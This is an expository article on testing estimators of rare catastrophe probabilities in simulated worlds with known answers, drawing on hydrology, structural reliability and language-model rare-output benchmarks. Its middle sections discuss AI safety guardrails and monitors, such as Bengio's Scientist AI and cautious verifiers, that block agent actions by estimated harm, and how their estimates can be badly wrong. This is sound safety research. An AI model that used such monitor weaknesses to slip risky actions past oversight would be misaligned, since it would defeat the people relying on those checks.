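# Testing Estimates of Rare Catastrophes in Simulated Worlds with Known Probabilities

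## Why build worlds in which the chance of catastrophe is known

Engineers and AI safety researchers sometimes have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened. They can test an estimation method in a test world, which is an artificial process, usually a computer program, whose builder knows the chance of the catastrophe. The builder hides that chance, gives the method some data, and sees whether the method can recover the chance from the data. Test worlds are useful because real-world records provide almost no way to check a very small probability.

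Suppose every trial (a day of running a plant, a surgical operation, one action by a software agent) carries the same unknown chance p of catastrophe, the trials are independent, and n of them have passed without one. The chance of seeing no catastrophe in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound, because any larger p would have made that result less than 5% likely. Since ln 0.05 is close to −3, the bound is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons who were claiming zero deaths in their series of keyhole operations to use the rule, and gave it for n above 30. The standard formula for a confidence interval fails here because, with no events, it gives an estimate of zero and a margin of error of zero. Winkler,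 Smith and Fryback start from this problem in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*.

It takes about three million trials without a catastrophe to bring the upper bound on its chance down to one in a million. If a trial is a year of running one plant, nobody will ever have that record. Even then, it would show only that the chance is not much above one in a million, so it could not show that an estimate of one in a billion was too low. With shorter records, large errors can go undetected. If the true chance is one in 100,000 and a method puts it ten times lower, 100,000 trials will still pass without an event about 37% of the time. Pooling forecasts of different catastrophes does not help much either. If a million separate forecasts each give a chance of one in a million, we should expect one event in total, and seeing none or two would be weak evidence about their accuracy.

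### The test and its parts

The builder of a test world can calculate the probability of a catastrophe without waiting for one to happen. The builder first writes a mechanism, a causal route to the catastrophe, and sets its numbers. For example, a plant might have a main pump, a backup pump and an alarm, each out of action on 1% of days, independently of the others. The plant floods on any day when all three are out. The true probability of a flood, meaning its probability under the mechanism as written, is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million per day.

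The builder keeps the failure rates secret, says what counts as a flood, and releases a limited record, such as 200 days of logs showing which components worked. The logs will almost certainly contain no flood. The system under test estimates the probability of a flood from the logs, and the builder compares the estimate with the true value. A harder version of the test would also hide the rule for flooding, or add a second cause of flooding for which the logs contain little evidence.

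The estimator is the whole system under test, and it usually has two parts. The world model, which may be learned or written by a person, assigns probabilities to what happens next or to whole histories. The inference method uses the world model to estimate the probability of the catastrophe, for example by simulating many histories and counting those in which it occurs. The builder scores the estimate against a reference value, the number treated as the true probability when scoring. For the plant, the reference value equals the true probability because the builder can multiply three numbers exactly. In a more complicated world, the builder may have to compute the reference value by simulation, which introduces error, so it may differ from the true probability.

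### Two errors in one number

An estimate can be wrong because the world model is wrong about the world or because the inference method is wrong about the world model. A simple identity separates the two:

ln(estimate / truth) = ln(estimate / exact probability under the learned model) + ln(exact probability under the learned model / truth)

The learned model's probability cancels, so the identity holds for any nonzero values. The inference error compares the estimate with the learned model, and the model error compares the learned model with the truth. Because both errors are logarithms, being ten times too high and being ten times too low give errors of equal size and opposite sign. The inference error and the model error can therefore offset each other.

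This can easily happen in the plant. Suppose the 200 days of logs contain one failure of each component instead of the two the builder would have expected. The world model uses the observed failure rate for each component, which is 1/200, or 0.5%. The exact probability of a flood under that model is 0.005³, or 1.25 × 10⁻⁷, which is one-eighth of the true probability. The model error is ln(1/8), about −2.08.

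Suppose the inference method uses brute force, simulating a million days from the world model and counting the floods. The expected count is one eighth of a flood. In roughly one run out of nine, the method finds exactly one flood, and the estimator reports a chance of one in a million. The inference error is then ln 8, or about +2.08, but the total error is zero because the lucky draw exactly cancels the world model's error.

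A builder who scores only the final number would give this estimator a perfect score. But if the builder repeats the simulation with fresh random numbers, the estimator will most likely find no floods and report a probability of zero. And if an engineer replaces the simulation with exact multiplication, the answer falls to 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ and the score gets worse, even though the change only removed a mistake.

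More computation will shrink the inference error in this example but not the model error; reducing the model error takes more data or better assumptions. A tester should therefore want the exact probability under the learned model whenever the model is small enough to solve or fast enough to sample at great length.

### Guardrails that act on a probability

In AI safety these errors matter because several researchers want to use an estimated probability of harm to decide what an AI system may do. A guardrail here is a check that blocks an action when its estimated probability of harm exceeds a threshold. The best-known proposal is the "Scientist AI" of the machine-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio and LawZero, the nonprofit where he is scientific director. They want to train a non-agentic system, one that predicts without pursuing goals of its own, and use it to monitor AI agents. Campus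 Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025), a report on LawZero's launch that June, already described a system that would block actions it rated too risky. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio described a guardrail that checks whether each proposed action is likely to cause harm and rejects it if so.

The threshold in such a scheme has to be very low if the harm is a catastrophe and the agent takes many actions. An agent that takes a million actions, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of disaster, has about a 63% chance of causing at least one. A guardrail meant to prevent that must distinguish a one-in-a-million chance from a one-in-a-billion chance, a range in which real-world records provide no feedback. If its estimates there are ten times too low, it will allow actions ten times riskier than its designers intended.

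*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), the latest formal statement of the proposal, distinguishes three probabilities. Q is what the trained predictor outputs. P_n is the exact Bayesian posterior, the answer that a reasoner with unlimited computing would reach from the same prior beliefs and the same n items of data. P* is the unknown distribution that generates the data. The ratio of Q to P_n gives the inference error defined above, and the ratio of P_n to P* gives the model error. More computing brings Q closer to P_n, but P_n can still be wrong if the data are thin or the prior is bad.

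Their central theorem bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, with danger measured by P_n, not by P*. They write that their theorems do not settle whether P_n accounts for the relevant hazards. They also leave out harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computing. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement of 2 July, also limits its claim to hidden goals inside the predictor, and describes the argument as a formal case resting on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. These limits are reasonable for a theorem, but a predictor with no hidden goals can still be wrong by a factor of a thousand about a rare disaster, and a guardrail built on it would be wrong by the same factor.

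"Guaranteed-safe AI", a research programme that Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in 2024, faces the same difficulty. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) describe its components as a world model, a safety specification that defines the unacceptable states, and a verifier that checks whether an action would violate the specification. They propose a cautious verifier, which takes the theories of the world that remain plausible given the data and selects one that predicts a high chance of harm. If even that theory puts the chance of harm below a threshold, the action may go ahead. Under stated conditions, this method gives an upper bound on the true chance of harm, provided that the true theory had some prior weight. They tested the verifier in a small simulated gambling problem where they knew the true probability of an explosion. They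 list correcting a learned predictor's errors among the open problems.

Other researchers have a complete model but still cannot calculate the probability directly from it. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes work at the Alignment Research Center on AI failures that are too rare for random sampling to find. Hilton argues that these failures still matter because a change in the inputs can make them far more likely. His team tested its methods on small language models, using a harmless event in place of a catastrophe. The event was the model ranking one particular word-piece, such as "tree", as the most likely output. The team estimated the reference probability from a billion samples and gave each method computation equivalent to roughly 100,000 runs of the model. Because the methods received the model and the distribution of its inputs, there was no model error, and the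 test measured only inference.

### Floods and failing structures

Hydrologists were running such tests by the 1970s, before they were used for AI. A levee may need to withstand a flood with a one-in-a-thousand chance of occurring in any year, but the river's record may cover only thirty years. Hydrologists therefore fix the probability and estimate the size of the flood, rather than estimating the probability of a given flood. Slack, Wallis and Matalas (1975), in *On the value of information of flood frequency analysis*, used computer-generated flood records to compare the distributions that engineers commonly fitted. As Houghton (1977) describes the method in *Birth of a Parent*, they drew synthetic flows from a known parent distribution and fitted an assumed distribution to each record. With no information about the true distribution or the costs of building too high or too low, the normal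 distribution generally did better than the Gumbel, log-normal and Weibull distributions.

The same three hydrologists soon found a problem with the parent distributions when they compared the skewness of real and simulated flood records. Skewness here is roughly how far the largest floods stretch out the upper tail. According to *Multiscaling and skew separation in regional floods* (Dawdy and Gupta, 1995), the hydrologists ran 100,000 simulations with seven common distributions, and in all 14 regions of the United States, skewness varied more among the real records than among the simulated ones. Houghton responded with a more flexible parent, the five-parameter Wakeby distribution, which could reproduce the variation.

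Landwehr, Matalas and Wallis (1979), in *Quantile Estimation with More or Less Flood-Like Distributions*, built six Wakeby worlds, generated at least 20,000 records of 31 values from each, and ran five estimators on them. In the most skewed world, the one-in-a-thousand flood was 12.92 in the study's units. The Gumbel distribution, fitted by maximum likelihood, underestimated it by 6.05 on average, nearly half, and the log-normal underestimated it by 3.60. Fitting a Wakeby distribution overestimated it by only 1.26, but the estimates varied so much that their mean squared error was about three times that of the Gumbel and log-normal fits. A tester who looked only at mean squared error would therefore have preferred methods that underestimate the flood and lead to levees that are too low, and Landwehr and colleagues warned about this. Part of the problem was that the records were short, with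 an average skewness of 1.69 when the true skewness in that world was 4.14. Landwehr and colleagues also warned that good performance in an invented population may be irrelevant to real rivers that do not resemble it.

Structural engineers developed much the same test for a different problem. They describe a structure with a performance function of random loads and strengths, which is negative when the structure fails, and they need to know the probability of failure. *A benchmark study on importance sampling techniques in structural reliability* (Engelund and Rackwitz, 1993) compared methods that oversample failures and then correct for the oversampling. Published test functions now come with failure probabilities. *Reliability problems*, a collection from the Dutch research organisation TNO, includes a function of six variables with a failure probability of 7.84 × 10⁻⁴, and the Technical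 University of Munich offers an example with a reference probability of one in a million.

In 2019 TNO turned such problems into a blind contest. Its staff chose problems that only they knew and kept the performance functions on their own servers, where entrants could query them using any method. TNO's *Results* later published the functions and reference solutions and compared the submissions with them. The contest was nearly a pure hidden-probability test, but it tested only inference, because entrants could query the mechanism directly instead of learning it from a record. TNO cautions that some of the reference values are not exact because they come from numerical methods, and that recomputing them may give a small difference in the second decimal.

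## How the true probability is fixed, and how exactly it is known

The plant with two pumps and an alarm was easy to solve because its components failed independently and only one combination of failures caused a flood. When failures depend on one another or develop over several days, builders can't just multiply three probabilities. They get the true probability from a closed formula, from the exact solution of a finite Markov chain, or from simulation, running the world many times and counting the catastrophes. Formulas are exact but cover very few worlds, while simulation gives an approximate answer for almost any world that a computer can run.

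### Worlds with a closed formula

The gambler's ruin is the classic example. A gambler bets one pound a round, wins each round with chance w, loses with chance 1 − w, and stops only when the money is gone. Let h(i) be the chance of eventual ruin for a gambler who holds i pounds. After one round the gambler holds i + 1 or i − 1 pounds, so

h(i) = w·h(i + 1) + (1 − w)·h(i − 1), with h(0) = 1

If w is above one half, so that the money tends to grow, the solution is h(i) = ((1 − w)/w)ⁱ. For a gambler who wins two rounds in three, (1 − w)/w is one half, so the chance of ruin starting from 20 pounds is (1/2)²⁰, or one in 1,048,576. Starting from 30 pounds, it is about one in a billion. The same formula fits any reserve that tends to grow but can run out, such as an insurer's cash.

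Structural engineers often use a linear failure boundary instead. In *Cross-entropy-based importance sampling with failure-informed dimension reduction for rare event simulation*, Uribe, Papaioannou and colleagues (2020) tested their method on a system with up to 1,000 inputs, each drawn independently from the standard normal distribution. The system fails when the sum of the inputs, divided by the square root of their number, reaches a threshold β. For any number of inputs, this scaled sum also follows the standard normal distribution, so the chance of failure is Φ(−β), where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. Uribe and colleagues could therefore choose probabilities from one in ten down to one in ten billion, then calculate the corresponding thresholds, which ranged from 1.282 to 6.361.

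These worlds are very easy to solve, and the builder can make the catastrophe as rare as they like by changing one number. But very little can happen in them. The gambler's world has no repairs and only one way to go broke. The engineers' world may have 1,000 inputs, but failure depends only on their sum, so all the risk lies along a single direction. The engineers' method looks for the few directions that matter most, which gives it an advantage in this world that it may not have in one where failure depends on many directions at once.

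### Solving a plant exactly

A finite Markov chain has a fixed list of states, and the chance of moving to each state depends only on the current one. Suppose an operator checks a plant once a day. If the plant is normal today, it has a 0.001 chance of being degraded tomorrow and otherwise stays normal. If it is degraded, it has a 0.899 chance of returning to normal, a 0.1 chance of staying degraded, and a 0.001 chance of failing catastrophically.

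Let h be the chance that a plant which has just become degraded fails before it recovers. The builder finds h by looking one day ahead. The plant may fail at once, it may stay degraded and face the same chance h again, or it may recover, in which case this spell ends safely:

h = 0.001 + 0.1·h + 0.899·0

Subtracting 0.1·h from both sides gives 0.9·h = 0.001, so h = 1/900. A normal day has a 0.001 chance of starting a degraded spell. The chance that a given normal day leads to a failure before the next recovery is therefore 0.001 × 1/900, or exactly one in 900,000 (about 1.1 in a million).

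The builder has to say which probability the number refers to, because one plant has several. The chance of catastrophe is one in 900 per degraded spell and one in 900,000 per normal day. Over a year that starts on a normal day, it is about one in 2,500, which the builder can calculate by applying the daily probabilities 365 times. If an estimator gave the yearly chance when the tester expected the daily one, its answer would look wrong by a factor of several hundred, even if its model of the plant were perfect.

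Builders can solve larger chains in the same way, with one equation for each state that is neither a catastrophe nor a safe ending. In matrix form the equations are (I − Q)h = r, where I is the identity matrix, Q holds the chances of moving between those states, r holds each state's chance of going straight to catastrophe, and h holds the unknown probabilities. Solving k equations by ordinary elimination takes roughly k³/3 multiplications, so a laptop can solve 1,000 equations in about a second.

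This allows much more complex worlds than a closed formula. The builder can add repairs, backups, warning states and several routes to failure, and see how each one changes the risk. For example, if repairs are slower, so that a degraded plant recovers with chance 0.099 and stays degraded with chance 0.9, h rises to 0.001/0.1, or 1%. The chance of catastrophe per normal day becomes nine times larger, although a degraded plant is no more likely to fail on any given day.

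The number of states limits the method. A plant with 30 components, each working or broken, has 2³⁰ states (over a billion), and each further component doubles that. Tracking history adds states too. If a pump's chance of failing depends on how many days it has run hot, the builder needs a separate state for each number of days. Methods that skip impossible transitions can handle much larger chains than plain elimination, but each added component still doubles the number of states.

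Standard double-precision arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits. If a builder computes the chance of safety and subtracts it from one, most of those digits are lost when the catastrophe is very rare, and a probability below about 10⁻¹⁶ may come out as zero. Solving for the chance of catastrophe directly avoids this.

### Counting catastrophes in simulation

If the world is too large to solve, the builder can run it n times and count the catastrophes. Call the count K and the true probability p. The estimate K/n is right on average. Each run contributes a variance of p(1 − p), so K/n has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), and dividing by p gives the relative standard error:

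√(p(1 − p)/n) / p = √((1 − p)/(np))

When p is small, the relative standard error is close to 1/√(np), where np is the expected number of catastrophes. A builder therefore needs about 100 catastrophes for 10% precision and about 10,000 for 1%. For the daily plant, 10% precision takes 90 million simulated normal days.

Measuring a probability of one in a billion takes about 10¹¹ runs, and Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) give the same figure in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. They timed the generation of ten tokens (word-pieces) on one A100, a data-centre processor. At their speeds, 10¹¹ runs would take nearly 15 years with GPT-2 Small, a language model with about 120 million parameters, and about 160 years with a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma-2.

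In return, simulation works for almost any world. The mechanism can even be a trained neural network that nobody knows how to solve, as in the language-model test that Hilton described. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) ran 2³² random inputs, about 4.3 billion, for each of 24 combinations of small model and input distribution. The event was again the model ranking one target token highest. For each combination, they randomly picked 256 target tokens from those with reference values between one in a billion and one in 100,000.

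At a true probability of one in a billion, 2³² runs yield about 4.3 events on average. The count will fall between one and nine about 97% of the time, which puts the reference value between 0.23 and 2.1 in a billion. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, reused these reference values and calculated relative standard errors of 48% at one in a billion, 15% at one in 100 million and 4.8% at one in ten million.

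Parulekar and Liu checked whether this noise affected their results by repeating their comparisons using only targets with at least 20 reference events, which caps the relative standard error at about 22%, and again with at least 50, which caps it at about 14%. On the full benchmark, with a score that treats overestimates and underestimates about equally, their new method outperformed the main alternative on two of the three models and tied on the third. After filtering, its lead was no longer consistent, especially on the two-layer model, and they did not claim that it was better in every case. When they gave extra weight to the rarest events, their method stayed ahead under both filters.

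Filtering makes the reference values more reliable by removing the rarest targets. A cutoff of 20 events in 2³² runs corresponds to a probability of 4.7 in a billion and removes 480 of the one-layer model's 2,048 targets. A cutoff of 50 events corresponds to 12 in a billion and removes 712. The benchmark nominally reaches one in a billion, but its reference values are good to about 14% only down to roughly one in 100 million.

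The cutoff at one in a billion also causes a bias. A target needs at least five events to enter the pool, since four would put its reference value just below the cutoff. A token whose true probability is exactly one in a billion will have five or more events about 43% of the time, and its reference value will then be too high. An estimator that gave the token's exact probability would therefore be penalized as if it had underestimated it.

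I don't think this noise matters much, because the estimators' own errors were much larger. When Parulekar and Liu re-ran two of the methods on a sample of targets, the typical spread of errors across tokens was at least a factor of four in every setting. The noise in the reference values is at most a factor of about 1.6, which is enough to change the order of two methods that perform almost equally well, but not to obscure an estimate that is wrong by a factor of 1,000.

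### Getting more from each run

A builder who knows the mechanism can estimate the true probability with fewer simulated days than counting catastrophes requires. In the daily plant, each degraded day carries a 0.001 chance of failure, so the builder can simulate normal days, count the degraded days that follow, and multiply by 0.001. This gives the same answer on average as counting failures, but degraded days are 1,000 times more common. The reference value therefore reaches 10% precision after about 110,000 normal days instead of 90 million.

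Yang and colleagues applied this idea to language models. They hold the prompt fixed and ask how often a chosen token appears anywhere in the model's output. A language model produces one token at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. So instead of recording whether the target appeared, they add up the probabilities of the target at each step until it first appears:

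reference contribution of one run = Σ P(target is next, given the output so far), summed over the steps before the target has appeared

The target can appear for the first time at only one step, so the average of this sum over many runs is exactly the chance that it appears at all. Every run contributes to the average even if the target never appears, and the same run can be used for every token in the vocabulary. The table gives the reported precision for the rarest event of several kinds.

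| Event | Model and output length | Runs | Reference value | Relative standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token appears | GPT-2 Small, 50 tokens | 1,024,000 | 3.97 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.74% |
| One token appears | Gemma-2, 10 tokens | 1,024,000 | 1.08 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.32% |
| Three tokens appear in a set order | 10 tokens | 512,000 | 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.16% |
| Three tokens appear in any order | 10 tokens | 512,000 | 3.72 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.17% |
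| A classifier rates the text as profane | GPT-2 Small, 10 tokens | 512,000 | 8.59 × 10⁻⁵ | 15.07% |
| A classifier rates the text as profane | Gemma-2, 10 tokens | 512,000 | 6.25 × 10⁻⁵ | 17.68% |

Plain counting would need about five trillion runs to match the precision of the Gemma-2 value near one in a billion. But the gain over plain counting depends on the event's structure. With three tokens, a run contributes nothing until two of them have appeared. For the profanity classifier, Yang and colleagues fell back on plain counting, and the 17.68% error comes from having only 32 profane outputs. Profanity is the event in the table most like a real safety failure, and its reference value is the least precise, even though it is tens of thousands of times more common than the rarest single token. Yang and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty and describe building events that are at once realistic,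 rare and verifiable as a research topic in its own right.

The small standard errors in the first two rows may also understate the true error, because the builder estimates them from the same runs as the reference value. Suppose a model produces some unusual phrase once in ten million runs, and the target token then follows with probability 0.1. This route alone adds 10⁻⁸ to the target's probability, about nine times the smallest value in the table. Yet a million runs would miss the phrase about 90% of the time. The reference value would then be far too low, and its standard error would not reflect the missing probability. A builder who relies on simulation therefore still partly faces the same problem as the estimators.

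### When the program differs from its specification

A reference probability estimated by simulation always has an error bar. An exact solution has none, but it is exact only for the equations the builder solved. The data come from a program, and if that program contains a mistake, those equations don't describe the simulated world that produced the data.

Suppose the program for the daily plant draws a random number between 0 and 1 on each degraded day. The plant should recover if the number is below 0.899, stay degraded if it is between 0.899 and 0.999, and fail otherwise. If the programmer types 0.998 instead of 0.999, the daily chance of failure doubles to 0.002, and nobody would notice the mistake by reading a few hundred days of logs. The program that produced the data determines the true probability of catastrophe, which is now about 2.2 in a million per normal day, while the reference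 value worked out on paper is still 1.1 in a million. An estimate that matched the program perfectly would therefore appear to be twice as high as it should be.

Limited precision can also make a very small probability wrong, even if the builder typed it correctly. Many programs draw random numbers in single precision, as multiples of 2⁻²⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸. If the builder sets a catastrophe to occur when a draw falls below 10⁻⁹, only a draw of exactly zero triggers it, and it happens about 60 times as often as intended. If the builder sets it to occur when a draw exceeds 1 − 10⁻⁹, the computer rounds that threshold to 1 and the catastrophe never happens. Building the rare event out of several more common steps, as in the daily plant, avoids both errors.

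The best protection is to calculate the probability exactly and also estimate it by simulation. If the builder simulates 90 million normal days with the actual program, a correct plant should fail about 100 times, give or take 10, while the mistyped one would fail about 200 times. Another check, which needs less computation, is to simulate a single day a million times, starting the plant in its degraded state each time. The correct program should give about 1,000 failures and the mistyped one about 2,000. However, this tests each transition separately, so it can miss a mistake in how the program joins them. A trained language model has no separate specification to depart from, but it also has no exact solution to check the simulation against.

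### Suites with exact answers to other questions

Some recent test suites provide exact ground truth for quantities other than the probability of a catastrophe. Pleiss, Schmidt and Schiffer (2026), in *Synthetic Monitoring Environments for Reinforcement Learning*, generate control tasks for agents that learn by trial and reward. Each task comes with its optimal policy, the rule that gives the best action in every state, so a tester can calculate an agent's exact regret, or how far it falls short of the best action, at every step. The current state and action determine the next state, with no randomness.

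Knowing the best action does not give the probability of a disaster, and Pleiss and colleagues did not design the suite to provide that probability. They say that it does not simulate heavy-tailed distributions, discontinuous dynamics or severe bottlenecks, which are common sources of rare catastrophes. A builder could still use it to calculate some tail probabilities. Each state is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, and they prove that a state that starts out uniformly distributed stays uniform after any fixed action. The builder could define a catastrophe as six chosen numbers all being below 0.1 at once, which would have a probability of exactly 0.1⁶, or one in a million, at any given step. But the proof covers only actions chosen in advance. When an agent reacts to what it observes, the distribution may no longer be uniform, and the builder would have to go back to estimating the probability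 by simulation.

Crafter-OO comes closer to a world with catastrophes. *One Life to Learn* (Khan, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt the survival game Crafter as a program with no hidden variables, so the current state and the action fix the exact chances of what happens next. Zombies move partly at random, and the player can die. However, the exact chances for one step don't directly give the chance of dying within 1,000 steps. A state in Crafter-OO can have more than 100 entries, and even 100 yes-or-no entries would allow about 10³⁰ states, far too many to solve as a Markov chain.

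Khan and colleagues test whether a learned model ranks the true next state above impossible ones, and how many edits would turn its predicted state into the real one. They do not score models on long-run probabilities. Because random play might miss rare or important events, they also write short scripts that start the game in a suitable state and cause a particular event, such as a fight. This is a sensible way to check that a model correctly predicts what happens in a fight, but it doesn't test the model's estimate of how often fights occur. In the daily plant, the equivalent would be starting every test in the degraded state. A model could then get the 1/900 chance of failure exactly right and still be wrong by any factor about the 0.001 chance of becoming degraded, which would make its estimate of the catastrophe's probability wrong by the same factor.

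## What the data can reveal about a mechanism that has not yet fired

The builder knows the true probability, but the estimator has only a record of limited length, and a rare mechanism often leaves no trace in it. Let r be the chance that a mechanism fires in any one record, where a record might be a day of plant logs or one play of a game. A single record misses the mechanism with chance 1 − r. If the records are independent, these chances multiply:

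P(all n records miss the mechanism) = (1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−nr)

The rule of three uses this expression to bound an unknown chance. A builder knows r and can use the same expression to calculate how often an estimator will receive data with no sign of the mechanism. For a mechanism that fires once in a thousand records, the chances are as follows.

| Records (n) | Expected firings (nr) | Chance that every record misses |
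|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 90.5% |
| 200 | 0.2 | 81.9% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 36.8% |
| 3,000 | 3 | 5.0% |
| 5,000 | 5 | 0.67% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.005% |

The result depends almost entirely on nr, the expected number of events. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) gives the same 0.67% for 1,000 trials of an event with probability 0.005, where nr is also five.

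Only new records count towards n. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Aguilar Martín (2026) had language models write programs that reproduce a small chess-like game, using a rulebook and about 40 games of random play. The rulebook left out one rule, which gave the win to the player with more pieces if a game reached its move limit. That rule decided 76 of 3,000 random games, so a sample of 40 should miss it about 36% of the time. In 20 attempts, ten samples missed it, slightly more than the seven or so that the formula predicts. Nine of the ten programs written from those samples matched every sampled move and passed the acceptance check without containing the rule. The models had revised their programs several times, but always against the same games, in which the rule never came up.

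A separate validation set helps only by adding its own records. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule*, proves that the exponents for the two sets add. If a model learns from 200 days of logs and a tester checks it against 200 more, the chance that a mechanism with a one-in-a-thousand probability of firing each day appears in neither set is 0.999⁴⁰⁰, or 67%.

The chance of seeing no trace of the mechanism also depends on whether the records are independent. Suppose one plant in ten has a wiring fault that triggers the mechanism on 1% of days, and the other nine can never trigger it. The average rate is still one in a thousand per day, but the chance that 1,000 days of logs from a single plant never show the mechanism is 90%, instead of the 37% expected if days were independent, because the plant probably has no fault. For dependent records, Aguilar Martín replaces (1 −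 r)ⁿ with a product of terms (1 − rᵢ), where rᵢ is the chance that record i shows the mechanism given that no earlier record did. This product is exact, but calculating it requires more than the average rate.

### Two plants with nearly the same log

World A is the daily plant with a degraded state. Its risk of catastrophe is 1 in 900,000 per normal day. World B is the same plant with a hidden extra route to catastrophe. Each normal day, it has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing without first becoming degraded, which lowers its chance of staying normal from 0.999 to 0.99899. Its total risk is 1/900,000 + 1/100,000 = 1/90,000 per normal day, exactly ten times the risk in World A.

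An estimator receives 10,000 days of logs, about 27 years, from one of these worlds. The log gives the plant's state each day and contains no catastrophe. It will probably contain about ten degraded spells, but these don't help tell the worlds apart, because every step into or out of the degraded state has the same chance in both. The only step in the log whose chance differs is the one from a normal day to another normal day. That step is 0.999/0.99899, or about 1.00001, times as likely in World A, so over 10,000 days the whole log is about 1.1 times as likely in World A.

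So a record of 27 quiet years barely changes the odds between two plants whose risks differ by a factor of ten. *Inferring the success parameter p of a binomial model from small samples* uses (1 − p)ⁿ in the same way, as a factor comparing a candidate value p with zero. When p is far below 1/n, the factor is close to 1, so observing no events in n trials gives almost no reason to favor zero over p.

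Multiplying the odds in favour of World A by 20 would take about 300,000 quiet days, or 820 years, and even that might not settle the matter. *Lectures on Statistics in Theory* (2018) gives a physics example with the same numbers, in which a theory predicts three events on average and an experiment detects none. If the theory is true, that result has only a 5% chance. But by Bayes' theorem, a physicist who was 99% sure of the theory beforehand should still be 83% sure of it afterwards.

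If the plant is really World B, the quiet days are misleading. Each one shifts a little more weight to World A until the hidden route fires. A single log entry showing a normal day followed by a catastrophe then rules out World A, where such a step is impossible.

A builder can also lose the factor of 1.1 by accident. If they rerun each world until it produces a log without a catastrophe, every log from both worlds will lack one, so the absence of a catastrophe will no longer be evidence for either world.

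### Two right answers

Suppose the estimator starts with equal weight on the two worlds. After the quiet log, World A has a probability of 1.105/2.105, or 52.5%, and World B has 47.5%. The posterior predictive probability is the average of the two risks with these weights:

0.525 × (1.11 × 10⁻⁶) + 0.475 × (11.1 × 10⁻⁶) ≈ 5.9 × 10⁻⁶

An ideal reasoner with this prior should therefore report 5.9 in a million per normal day, even though that is about five times too high if the plant is World A and about half the true value if it is World B.

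Winkler and colleagues use a medical case to argue that predicting a single case calls for the mean estimate of a rate rather than its upper bound. One author's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. To work out how likely she was to have the disorder, her family needed the test's false-positive rate. The rule of three puts that rate at no more than 0.023%, and this upper bound gives her a 1.8% chance of having the disorder. The posterior mean of 1 in 14,000, which drew on expert opinion as well as the record, gives 5.3%. The seemingly cautious upper bound therefore made the disorder seem less likely than the mean did.

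The tester has to specify which target the estimates are scored against. The target is the true probability if the tester wants to know how far wrong a guardrail would be in this particular plant, and the posterior predictive probability if the tester wants to know whether the estimator reasoned well from its data. Confusing the two can reward the wrong system. For example, when scored against the true probability in World A alone, the ideal reasoner has a model error of ln 5.3, or +1.66, while an estimator that never considered a hidden route could have an error of zero.

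The cautious verifier that Bengio and colleagues proposed is meant to give an upper bound, so it aims at neither target. They argue that averaging the competing theories could understate the danger, because the correct theory may be outweighed by the others. Their method multiplies each theory's predicted chance of harm by the theory's plausibility and uses the theory with the largest product. Here it selects World B and gives 11 in a million, which is correct in B and ten times too high in A. A tester shouldn't count that excess as a failure, since an upper bound is allowed to be too high.

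However, if the prior gives World B less than about a 10% chance, the method selects World A and gives an upper bound of 1.1 in a million, which is ten times too low if the plant is really World B. Bengio and colleagues prove only that the bound holds after some finite number of observations, and in this example quiet days make the problem worse. It would take a catastrophe through the hidden route to correct the estimate.

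The true and posterior predictive probabilities agree on average if the builder draws many worlds from a declared prior. Suppose the builder makes 10,000 plants, tosses a fair coin for each to choose between World A and World B, and runs each for 10,000 days. About 4,945 of the A plants and 4,475 of the B plants will have quiet logs. The true probability averages 5.9 in a million across all the quiet plants, which matches the ideal reasoner's answer, even though that answer is wrong for every individual plant. The estimator that leaves out the possibility of a hidden route now does badly, because its estimate of 1.1 in a million is about one-fifth of the average.

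The builder has to tell the estimator about the coin. Otherwise, an estimator that gives World B only a 1% chance beforehand will correctly arrive at 1.2 in a million after a quiet log. It would fail the test because its prior differed from the builder's, and its score would be a poor measure of how well it used the data.

### Priors when nothing has happened

Most statistical estimators start with a prior spread over every possible value of the probability, and when the data contain no events, the shape of that prior largely determines the answer. Winkler and colleagues show this with a new contrast agent, a substance given to patients before a scan, which caused no serious reactions in its first 167 patients. A uniform prior, which treats all probabilities from 0 to 1 as equally likely, gives the next patient a 0.59% chance of a reaction. The Jeffreys prior, another common default, gives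 0.30%. A prior that Winkler and colleagues built from the old agent's known risk, 15 in 10,000, gives 0.022%, so the highest estimate is 27 times the lowest.

Some priors that statisticians call noninformative are much more extreme. Kerman points out that, with one family of these priors, a single trial without an event can make an analyst almost certain that the probability is below any small value they choose.

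The usual defaults also give poor estimates for the plant. After 10,000 quiet days, a uniform prior gives a daily chance of catastrophe of 1 in 10,002, or about 100 in a million. That is 90 times too high in World A and 9 times too high in World B.

Giving the prior the right mean may not help either. *Improved control of Dirichlet location and scale near the boundary* (2024) tried a prior whose mean was the true probability, one in 1,000, with the weight of about ten observations. The resulting intervals contained the true value only about 10% of the time. The prior put about 90% of its probability below one in a million, and a small chance of large values raised its mean to one in 1,000.

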